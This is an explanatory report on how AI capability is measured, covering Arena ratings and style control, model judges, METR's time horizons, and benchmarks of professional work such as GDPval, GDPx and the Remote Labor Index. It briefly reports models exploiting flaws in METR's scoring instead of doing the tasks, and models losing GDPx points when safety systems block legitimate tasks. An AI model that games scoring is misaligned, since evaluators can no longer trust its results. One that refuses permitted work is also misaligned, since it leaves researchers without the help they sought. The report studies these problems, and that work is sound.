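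Because so many intervals overlap, Arena publishes a "rank spread" next to each model's rank. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose entire intervals lie above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of its own. Carbon could rank anywhere from first to fourth on text, and Fable 5.2 could rank as high as third. Carbon's 25-point lead over Fable 5.2 is still larger than chance would readily explain, but voters would choose Carbon about 54 times in 100, a difference few users would notice in a day's work.

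### What a rating is relative to

As on the ECI scale, only relative positions matter, so a rating has no meaning outside the fit that produced it. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which presents the site's open-source rating code, includes an example in which Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1124. Arena rated the same model at about 1450 on its live site in fall 2026.

Counting a tie as half a win for each side also narrows the gaps between ratings, because it pulls every result toward 50%. The leader has about 1526 points in Arena's usual text ranking and 1550 in a version without ties.

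Comparisons over months are harder because the pool of models changes. Arena retires models when a newer one in the same series appears, when cheaper and better ones exist, or when the developer withdraws access. A retired model gets no new votes, so its rating depends on what people asked and which models it faced while it was active. Suppose that in 2024 model Q beat model P, since retired, in 64% of votes, a lead of 100 points. In 2026 model R beats Q by the same margin, so the fitted ratings place R 200 points above P. But if users now ask harder questions, and Q would have led P by 200 points on those questions, R's lead over P on them is 300 points.

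In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of ordinary chats with a single model into battles, and in May it began counting those votes. They come from longer conversations with harder prompts and more coding, so the questions people vote on have changed. In these battles, voters favored the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if its developer had also made the model used earlier in the chat. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias. It also gives less weight to frequent pairings, so that popular models don't dominate the fit. This can correct for how often models met, but Arena still can't tell how a retired model would do with today's users.

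Over a few months the problem looks small. *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* (2026), a report by the Iranian news agency Mehr News, put Claude Fable 5 first in the text ranking on August 21 with a score of 1508. The model had 1504 at the end of November, and Claude Opus 4.6 moved by one point. Comparing current models with each other, or with one from a few months ago, is reasonably safe, but comparing them with a model that left the site two years ago requires much more trust in the chain of opponents between them.

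### Adjusting for length and formatting

Voters may prefer an answer because it is long or has tidy headings and lists. In August 2024, the group then running the site added an adjustment called style control. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains that the adjustment adds four measures of style to the same regression: length in tokens (word fragments) and the number of headers, lists and bold passages.

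For each vote, the program takes the difference between the two answers on a measure and divides it by their sum. The division makes the comparison proportional. An answer of 520 tokens is hardly longer than one of 500 (20/1,020, or 2%), but 40 tokens is twice as long as 20 (20/60, or 33%). After normalizing these values, the regression estimates how far each one shifts the odds of winning, alongside the strength of each model:

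log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + (style effects × style differences)

The ratings then estimate how often a model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.019 to 0.031 for lists, headers and bold text. If one normalized unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, a typical advantage in length was worth about 43 rating points, enough to win about 56% of votes against an otherwise equal model. Only 26 points separated first place from tenth in the text ranking in November 2026.

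The adjustment lowered the small models most. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, which suggests that style had helped them rank alongside much larger models. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th. A version of GPT-4o stayed first.

Style still affects how people rank current models. In fall 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 1513 in Arena's unadjusted ranking, and its predecessor Fable 5 scored 1491. With style control, they were roughly level at 1502 and 1504. Fable 5.1 probably writes longer or more heavily formatted answers. The adjusted scores are the better guide if the extra material is padding, but if it makes the answers more useful, the adjustment has removed a real improvement.

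The regression can't separate the effect of length from the effect of quality. As LMSYS acknowledges, its data are observational, and length often comes with quality, for example when a model reaches the right answer by explaining its reasoning step by step. Only an experiment that varied length while holding content fixed could isolate the effect of length. The four measures also leave out flattery, humor and a confident tone. In August 2025, Arena found that style had different effects in search than in ordinary chat, and it switched the search leaderboard back to unadjusted ratings by default.

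### What the votes measure

A vote records which of two answers one person preferred. If the person can't tell which answer is correct, the vote depends on other qualities. Early on, when the site had about 240,000 votes, its users' choices agreed well with those of expert raters. Models have since improved a lot, and their remaining mistakes are harder for ordinary users to spot.

Recent Claude models improved on ECI but not on Arena. Between Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, Anthropic's best ECI score rose by about 11 points, more than half the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. On Arena's text ranking, Fable 5.2 is two points below Fable 5, well within the margin of error. GPT-6 Astra, which held the ECI record until November, isn't in the text top ten. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reported a similar difference earlier in the year, when Gemini 3.1 Pro topped the Artificial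 Analysis index but came seventh in coding on Arena.

One explanation is that most people's everyday questions are no longer hard for the best models. Ratings have no upper limit in theory, but if two models both answer a question well, the vote depends on taste and the gap between their ratings shrinks toward zero. Building a working website is harder than answering a typical question, and users can see at once whether the buttons work. The web development ratings support this explanation. From August 21 to the end of November, the top text rating rose by 19 points, while the top web development rating rose by 131, from 1691 to 1822. The web development scale hardly moved over that period, since one established model, Kimi K3, went from 1674 to 1658.

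Voters may also want something different from what benchmarks measure. Scale AI, a data company, runs a rival ranking, *SEAL Showdown*, with its own users. The *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a Bradley–Terry fit that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. The ranking lists five Claude models both with and without extended reasoning. In four of the five pairs the version without it ranks higher, the opposite of the benchmark results, though the differences are only one or two places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is sixth without reasoning and eighth with it, although reasoning raised its ECI by more than four points. The chat version of GPT-5.2 shares first place, while the reasoning version at medium effort is eleventh.

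None of this evidence compares individual votes with correct answers, so it can't show how often people choose the wrong answer. It does show that a model can gain many votes with no change in its benchmark scores, or the reverse.

Arena has responded by narrowing the questions and adding other measures. Its Expert category, introduced in November 2025, keeps the 5.5% of prompts that show the most depth and specificity. People who ask such questions are probably better judges of the answers, but Arena classifies prompts without assessing voters' qualifications. OpenAI's GDPval goes further by having professionals compare finished work. Arena's small categories also give less precise ratings. In the October ranking reported in IT之家's *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), the coding leader had only 1,233 votes and an interval of ±17, while the top ten were all within 22 points of each other.

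In 2026, Mehr News reported, Arena also began verifying the checkable claims in answers, and it publishes the resulting factuality measure next to the votes. Its ranking of AI agents, launched in June, is based on what users do, such as downloading a file, retrying a request or correcting the model.

### Model judges in place of people

Another AI model can also compare two answers, and it can read far more of them than a person can. But its preferences, like a human voter's, don't by themselves measure capability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, tests a way to convert preferences into a measurement of capability.

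The researchers wanted to know whether a saturated benchmark still contains useful information, since models that solve the same task may differ in the quality of their solutions. They grouped models by half-year of release and used each group to predict the capability of the next. They counted a task as saturated if the three best older models had all solved it, and the judge saw only correct solutions to those tasks. They used item response theory to estimate each model's true capability from the remaining, harder tasks, and kept these estimates hidden from the judge.

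For each task, the judge read two correct solutions and guessed which came from the more capable model. It saw every pair in both orders to reduce position bias. Comparisons between older models, whose capabilities were already known, showed how much the judge's preference shifts as the capability gap grows. Comparisons between old and new models then placed the new ones on the same scale.

Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, predictions from the judge's direct comparisons had an average squared error of 0.26. A baseline that gave every new model the average capability of the older ones had an error of 1.37, but it is easy to beat because it assumes no progress. Simpler methods also had larger errors than direct comparison, at 0.86 for predictions from features such as length and 1.01 for asking a judge to grade each solution on its own. The judge was therefore responding to more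 than length.

The method worked best in coding, where its squared error of 0.14 means it was typically off by about 0.37 units. The eight models from early 2026 covered a range of about one unit in coding, and the best two were 0.2 apart. The judge could therefore separate strong models from weak ones, but it couldn't reliably rank models that were close together. In science and mathematics, the method's advantage over the baseline wasn't statistically significant.

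Much of the information was in the models' reasoning, which many developers hide. Removing it more than tripled the error in coding, cybersecurity and science. Even with the reasoning hidden, the judge beat the baseline in coding for all six closed models tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The researchers also ran the method on earlier periods, and in mathematics and science it failed to beat the baseline in four of ten. The worst failure came in early 2025, when the first reasoning models appeared in the data. In mathematics, the squared error was 0.24 for three ordinary models and 6.20 for five reasoning models. The judge underestimated the capability of those five by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Removing the reasoning text reduced the error only to 3.37.

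The reasoning models worked in a new way, and the relationship that the judge had learned from older models no longer held. Greater capability alone didn't cause the problem, since the judge's errors generally didn't grow as the gap between new and old models widened. A calibrated judge can keep an old benchmark useful while new models resemble their predecessors, but it may miss a sudden jump that comes from a new kind of model.

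## Measuring models by how long their tasks take a person

ECI scores and Arena ratings are meaningful only relative to other models' scores. METR's time horizon is measured in hours and minutes of human work. It is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model is expected to complete at a given rate, usually 50% (the 50% horizon).

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Benchmark scores had been rising quickly, but models still couldn't reliably do fairly low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance, and METR wanted a measure that people could connect with actual work. It had found that the time an expert needs for a task strongly predicts whether a model can do it. METR explained this by saying that AI agents, models that work through many steps using software tools, usually know enough for each step but have trouble stringing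 many steps together.

METR's chart of time horizons has reached many people outside the field, partly because someone who has never heard of GPQA Diamond still knows the difference between a ten-minute job and a day's work. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a syndicated New York Times article from April 2026, describes Wall Street investors studying the chart and AI companies competing for the highest score on it. METR has about 30 staff and gets most of its funding from philanthropic grants. It accepts free computing credits but no money from the major AI companies.

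The unit should also remain usable when the tasks change. When Artificial Analysis replaces tests in its index, the old scores can't be compared directly with new ones. METR can time people on new tasks too, so a two-hour horizon keeps its meaning as long as the old and new tasks represent the same kind of work.

### From timed tasks to a curve

METR's main suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives "implement this function" and "train this classifier" as typical instructions. A program scores each result as a success or a failure.

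Each task has to be a single piece of work that people couldn't easily divide among themselves. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand one-hour math problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complex system is a long task in METR's sense, because each fix reveals a problem that only someone who knows the earlier work can understand.

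METR then pays professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. These professionals average about five years of relevant experience, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. A task typically gets about four attempts. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only, which gives a slow outlier less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half.

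METR then connects each model to a harness, adjusts the setup on a small separate set of tasks, and runs the model six times on every task in the main set, with limits on time and on the amount of text it can produce. METR uses software and manual checks to look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work, and reviewers rescore those runs. An evaluation takes at least a week or two.

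Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results:

log-odds of success = *a* − *b* × log₂(human time)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The term log₂(human time) goes up by one whenever the human time doubles, so *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A higher *a* means a stronger model at any given *b*. Many of the tasks are variants of each other, so METR gives each task in a large family less weight, and nine related tasks together count as much as three unrelated ones.

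Suppose a model has a *b* of 0.6 and a 50% horizon of two hours. At a 50% success rate, the log-odds are zero. At 80%, the odds are 4 to 1, so the log-odds are ln 4, or 1.386. Reaching 80% therefore requires halving the task length 1.386/0.6, or 2.31, times, which shortens it by a factor of about five. The 80% horizon is about 24 minutes.

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
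| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 14% |

The gap can be wider in practice. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those figures imply a *b* of about 0.4, which gives a flatter curve than in the example.

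### Reading a time horizon

A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, although people often take it to mean that a model can work on its own for two hours. Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, corrects this misreading in a note for METR (2026). Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and have less to look up. A model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in twenty minutes, or run for a whole day on a different task without making progress.

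METR's testers see each task for the first time, while most professionals know their own project well. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

A 50% success rate could also mean that the model always solves half of the tasks, or that it solves each task half of the time. Actual results fall between the two. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Across all models and tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. So a user who gets a failure will often get another one by trying again, and six runs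 of one task contain much less information than single runs of six different tasks.

### The choice of 50%

Marcus wrote *Misplaced panic over AI progress* in response to the excitement over METR's estimate for Anthropic's Mythos model. He calls a 50% success rate an arbitrary and low bar and argues that a chart built on it doesn't address reliability at all. METR agrees that people shouldn't hand a model every task shorter than its horizon. Kwa notes that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, especially where mistakes are damaging or hard to spot.

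METR also publishes 80% horizons. They are much shorter but have grown at a similar rate, so METR expects horizons at higher levels of reliability to follow the same trend. It hasn't been able to test this. In the example above, the curve would put the 99% horizon at about 36 seconds, but that figure comes almost entirely from the assumed shape of the curve rather than from observed failures. Kwa estimates that METR would need around 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths to measure the 99% horizon properly. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the instructions or scoring, even a perfect model would succeed on only 98% of them, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

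The 80% horizon is also less informative because METR reads it from the same two-parameter curve. If a model improves only on long tasks, the best-fitting curve becomes flatter. That can lower the predicted success on short tasks, and so the 80% horizon, even though the model does those tasks as well as before. This may be why Opus 4.5 set a record for the 50% horizon while its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models. Kwa recommends a more flexible curve to anyone with enough tasks to fit one.

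Marcus also argues that Mythos hadn't exhausted METR's tasks, since a stricter threshold would leave plenty of room. He has a point, because a model's 80% horizon falls among shorter tasks, where the suite has more data. But the same flexible-curve problem applies, and a stricter threshold can't make up for the lack of long tasks, which help determine the slope.

An opposing criticism is that any fixed threshold is unfair to models, because people fail at long tasks too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes using the longest task length at which a model is still more reliable than METR's human testers. A model that solved 40% of the two-day tasks would then pass if the testers solved only 30%. But according to Kwa, testers often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's difficulty. Counting those failures would make the models look better than they are.

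### Growing and outgrowing the suite

The 2025 paper used 170 tasks. The shortest took a person a few seconds, and METR needed these to measure early models such as GPT-2. A handful took a working day or more. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that included the time horizons of that year's best models.

In early 2026, METR released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing or a model could trick the scoring. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then remeasured 14 models.

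| Model | 2025 suite, minutes (95% interval) | Time Horizon 1.1, minutes (95% interval) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

This was a practical test of whether human time remains a consistent measure when the tasks change, and the result was mixed. The five models kept the same ranking, and every new estimate in the table lies within the old interval. But a later version of GPT-4, not shown in the table, fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, slightly below the bottom of its old interval. Estimates also tended to fall for older models and rise for newer ones, which made progress look faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly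 different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

At the same time, METR changed the software that runs its tests. On the old tasks, this lowered o3's horizon from 94 minutes to 78 and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 minutes to 164. Most of the differences between the old and new software could be due to chance, but o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly higher with the old software. In March 2026, METR corrected its curve fitting, which cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to 4o4-ai's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a summary of a METR note.

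METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly resampling its task families, tasks and runs at random and refitting the curve. With the larger suite, the top of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. Even so, the intervals can be too wide to distinguish successive models. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously more capable. Kwa had noted in January 2026 that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because models tend to do well or badly on the same tasks. He still saw little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

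The larger suite soon ran out of difficult tasks too. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with the interval of 5 to 66 hours that made Lee unwilling to say how much better it was. Of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four reliably, according to a METR employee's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. With so few failures overall, some of the random samples contain hardly any. The curve fitted to such a sample stays high through the longest tasks and crosses 50% far beyond them, which is why the upper end of the interval is so high.

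In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Mythos was the last model on that version of the chart. A precise-looking figure above 16 hours would have come mostly from the shape of the curve. The METR employee still thought it implausible that agents would be failing half the time on 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. Agents had already written a browser and a C compiler, with imperfect but surprisingly good results. Those were very well-specified jobs that would take a person weeks or months.

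METR published its next update on November 20, 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) focus on abilities that could speed up AI research, and they add in the full title that these are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at work that calls for judgment than at coding. The longer tasks make it possible to measure more capable models, but the results rely more on estimates of how long people would need.

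### Equal multiples, unequal steps

On METR's logarithmic chart, a rise from 3 minutes to 30 takes up as much space as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold increases. Whether they represent equal improvements depends on how quickly tasks get harder for a model as they get longer for a person. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty.

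Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested that assumption on METR's own data, using all 228 tasks and 26 models. They used item response theory to estimate how difficult each task is for AI from the results of all the models that tried it. They then fitted a curve that could bend but never fall to the relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time, instead of METR's straight line.

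The curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task in METR's suite is barely harder for a model than a 2-minute one. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a fairly small improvement, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger improvement.

Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the bend also improved predictions on data that hadn't been used to fit the curves. They repeatedly held back a fifth of the task families, fitted the curves to the rest and predicted the missing results. They compared these predictions with those from a version of METR's formula that uses one slope for all models, which usually predicts better than separate slopes. The flexible curve did better on average on all 12 of their accuracy measures, but for most individual models the difference was small enough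 to be due to chance. The gains were clearest for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two methods gave almost the same curves.

The finding therefore mainly changes our understanding of progress in the GPT-4 period. A model with a 15-minute horizon looks almost four times as good as one with a 4-minute horizon, but the two had similar chances of success on tasks of every length. The finding has little effect on estimates for models like Opus 4.6.

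Nguyen and Fithian's method also gives each model an ability score that doesn't depend on human time. When they stretched and shifted those scores to fit METR's scale, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's straight line seems to have produced a good general measure of software ability, with labels in minutes that aren't quite right in the flat region. This is reassuring for tracking progress, but less so for anyone who wants to know what a model can do with a 20-minute task.

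The line may not stay straight for tasks longer than the present ones, which take up to about 30 hours. Difficulty might level off again between a week and a month, for example because projects that long mostly repeat the same kinds of work. A model's horizon could then jump from one week to four with little real improvement. Difficulty might also suddenly rise more steeply, in which case the horizon could stay still while models got much better. A formula that assumes a straight line can't show either change.

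### How good the human times are

All of these estimates treat the human times as known. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR based its results on "an exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers". People made about four attempts at a typical task, and only the successful ones count, so a task's official length can depend on one or two people.

METR acknowledges most of the specific problems, which don't all bias the results in the same direction. Its testers lack the background that people have in their own jobs, so the recorded times are probably longer than an insider would need. Top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would also be faster. Measured against either group, the models' horizons would be shorter. Leaving out failed attempts, however, makes the horizons look shorter than they are. If someone gives up after five hours, the task probably takes a person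 like that more than five hours, but METR ignores the attempt because so many testers stopped for irrelevant reasons. Using the ordinary mean instead of the geometric mean would also make the task times about 25% longer.

METR has no valid human time for 29% of the tasks in its suite, because too few people succeeded or there were no usable attempts, so it used an expert's estimate. The share is much higher among the long tasks that determine the best models' horizons. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more. The estimates can be visibly wrong. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, the contributor reports that METR's dataset lists the easy version of their task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

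Kwa responds that the trend over time matters more than any single horizon. The tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so misjudging some of them by a factor of two or three can't change the overall slope much. METR tested this by adding random errors to the human times, and its results hardly changed.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 29, 2026) is a more thorough test. It treated each human time as uncertain and carried that uncertainty through to the final estimates, including the failed attempts and the tasks that nobody had completed. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

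The horizons themselves moved much more. Taking failed attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%. If METR's testers as a group were unusually fast or slow by as much as individual testers typically differ from each other, every horizon would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. A published horizon of five hours could then really be a little over two hours or more than eleven. Ordinary uncertainty about the human times widened the intervals by a further 14%.

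The two results are consistent because most of these errors multiply all task lengths by a similar factor. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR recorded, every model's horizon doubles. The ratio between any two models' horizons stays the same, and so does the pace of improvement.

That argument fails if the error depends on the length of the task. Suppose average testers did the short tasks, but METR gave the hardest ones to its best testers, who finished in half the time an average tester would need. The horizons of old models would then be right, but those of recent models would be half of what they should be, so METR would have underestimated progress. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data and has asked METR for it. Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, has raised a related concern about the long tasks without human times. If METR consistently over- or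 underestimates how long these tasks take people, it could be wrong about how much progress sped up in 2025.

### Tidy tasks

Unlike most office or laboratory work, METR's tasks come with clear instructions, everything needed to complete them and a program that checks for success. Witkin considers this a fundamental weakness, and much of the evidence comes from METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real ones. Because a program scores the result, the tasks leave little room for open-ended solutions or value judgments. None involves cooperating or competing with anyone, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize irreversible mistakes.

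METR's original study found that models did worse on the messier tasks in its suite. METR later found that performance dropped substantially when it judged whole solutions instead of relying on automatic checks. A study listed in METR's *Notes* found that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of recent AI agents' solutions that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests.

This bias is hard to remove because developers can train a model on any task that a program can grade. Kwa explains that to avoid overestimating real-world performance, a benchmark would need automatically graded tasks more realistic than the ones AI companies build for training, and those companies have far more resources than METR.

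Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR found that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models saw the screen poorly. The method works poorly in some areas because the time a task takes a person barely predicts whether a model can do it. This is true of video understanding, and Nguyen and Fithian cite an April 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same weak connection across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. OpenAI found no connection between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs. Higher-priced jobs should usually take more hours, so you would expect models to succeed at them less often, and Kwa doesn't know why they didn't.

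METR points out that horizons have also risen exponentially in the other areas, even where their levels are very different. In a reply on Transformer, Witkin argues that many of the human times in that comparison were guesses by the people who labeled the tasks, that the tasks were just as unrealistic, and that AI companies were training heavily on all of them. Benchmarks that share these faults can't confirm each other. The objection weakens the case for a general law of progress, but it doesn't undermine METR's narrower claim about self-contained software tasks.

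OpenAI's internal figures give some idea of how much tidiness matters. In October 2026, its agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Fitting METR's curve through the middle of those two ranges gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. Eight months earlier, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which belongs to a weaker generation of models. The comparison is rough, since the models and tasks were different and OpenAI's task lengths are estimates. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses similar data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart, and forecasts that extend it, greatly exaggerate how long a research task AI can handle in practice.

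## Judging models on real work

A program can score METR's tasks because each has a definite end. Someone who orders a legal brief or a market analysis judges it by whether they can use it, which is a less exact and often tougher test. People who favor judging models on real work argue that this judgment determines what a model is worth, and that a new release can do much better on checkable tasks without changing the customer's judgment.

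Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) likens the usual approach to evaluation to searching under a streetlight. Evaluators want tests they can run quickly and often, so they pick clean tasks with clear endings, but most jobs also contain a lot of other work. Lee points out that an office task is often tied to several others, its goal can change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the finished work is any good.

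These omissions matter more if models improve faster on some tasks than on others. Developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a program can recognize success. Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work where success is difficult for a program to recognize. Scores on tasks a program can check may therefore rise faster than the models' usefulness.

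### Blind comparison with professionals

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025 to test models on professional work, such as legal briefs, slide decks and sales forecasts. Hundreds of experts helped build the tasks, which Epoch AI estimates probably cost millions of dollars. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, experts compared a model's output with a professional's without knowing which was which, and picked the better one or called them equal.

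When the benchmark launched, Claude Opus 4.1 almost matched the professionals in most sectors and was especially strong on retail, wholesale and government tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched them before the end of the year. Yet Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that AI's economic effects were still muted, and concluded that even this expensive benchmark had failed as an early sign of automation.

Part of the explanation may be that parity with a professional doesn't show whether a model's work is usable. Suppose graders call 40% of a model's outputs better than the professional's, 20% as good and 40% worse. The model is level with the professional, but the worse outputs could all be only slightly worse, or some could contain ruinous mistakes. Some newer tests deal with this by setting a minimum standard. In Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test described in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and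 Sol in ChatGPT Work*, a submission with one material error, such as an invented citation, scores zero on the main measure.

The tasks in benchmarks of economically valuable work are also tidier than those in a real job. Epoch AI describes them as well-defined and relatively self-contained, and says that high scores wouldn't imply that AI can do a whole digital profession. It does expect AI to become more useful as scores rise, with people delegating more and doing less by hand, much as programmers now do with coding agents.

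OpenAI has since built GDPval v2, an internal follow-up with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra and wrote 22% fewer tokens, according to IBTimes UK. This compares the two releases directly, but outsiders can't inspect the projects or test a competitor's model on them.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, thinks GDPval tests the wrong jobs. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) objects to choosing fields by their share of GDP, because AI's impact is uneven and many tasks aren't worth the price of a top model. The firm's benchmark, GDPx, leaves out government and real estate and covers fields such as chip design, finance, law and quantitative trading. SemiAnalysis made the benchmark's 206 tasks with 14 specialized data companies. When GDPx came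 out on November 1, 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%. By November 26, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 16.4%.

Both of those models lose points on GDPx when their safety systems block a task. Kan and colleagues therefore also publish a ranking that leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment (research on making models behave as intended) and gives partial credit in law and finance. They consider both rankings defensible. But a refusal is as useless as a wrong answer to someone choosing a model for biology research, so the ranking that counts refusals is the relevant one for them.

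### Would a client pay?

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on projects from online freelance platforms. According to Tech Brew (2025), the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, assembled the projects with Scale AI. Epoch AI describes them as multimedia projects that take people several days. An evaluator compares the AI's deliverable with a human professional's and counts the project as a success only if the AI's is at least as good.

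HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* describes the standard as whether a client would pay for the work. Sehwag, a researcher HCAMag interviewed about the index, gives the example of a window design. An AI might make something attractive, but nobody will buy it if the dimensions are wrong. She says agents can often complete parts of a project but can't reliably complete all of it.

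In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the index's 240 projects, or about 6. In mid-2026 the top score was still only 4.17% (about 10 projects), from Claude Opus 4.6 working through Anthropic's CoWork product. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% (about 99 projects) for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% (about 50 projects) each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Some of the rise since 2025 may come from better test conditions. Epoch AI thinks the first evaluations probably understated what the models could do, and says later ones improved on this. Better conditions can't account for much of the jump after mid-2026, because scores were still below 5% after the improvements.

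A strict standard also produces this sort of curve. A design with one serious fault fails just as a design with six does, so a model can improve for a long time while its score stays near zero. Once most of its work is nearly good enough, a small further improvement gets many projects accepted. Going from 21% to 41.3% multiplies the odds of success by about 2.6. Under the ECI formula, Fable 5.2's five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra would produce the same jump on a benchmark with a slope of 0.19, which is close to ARC-AGI's 0.21. Doubling the number of accepted projects makes a large practical difference, but a model doesn't have to be twice as capable to do it.

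### Epoch AI tests its own jobs

An organization can also try models on work it has already done and knows how to judge. In the February article, an Epoch AI writer picked three of his own tasks, spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get an AI to do it, and asked himself whether he would use the result.

Claude Code was asked to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. The site worked, but many of its predictions were far from the real model's and some features were missing. Claude Opus 4.5 was asked to write an article from survey results. After two rounds of feedback with about forty comments, the draft still had so many small errors that the writer preferred to start again. The last task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which takes the writer about two hours. Claude's browser extension had trouble copying and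 pasting the text. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, transferred the main text to one site but made up the footnotes.

The writer found the article easier to produce than the website would be, but he expected AI to manage the website first. He gave AI a 5% to 10% chance of doing each task to his satisfaction by the end of 2026.

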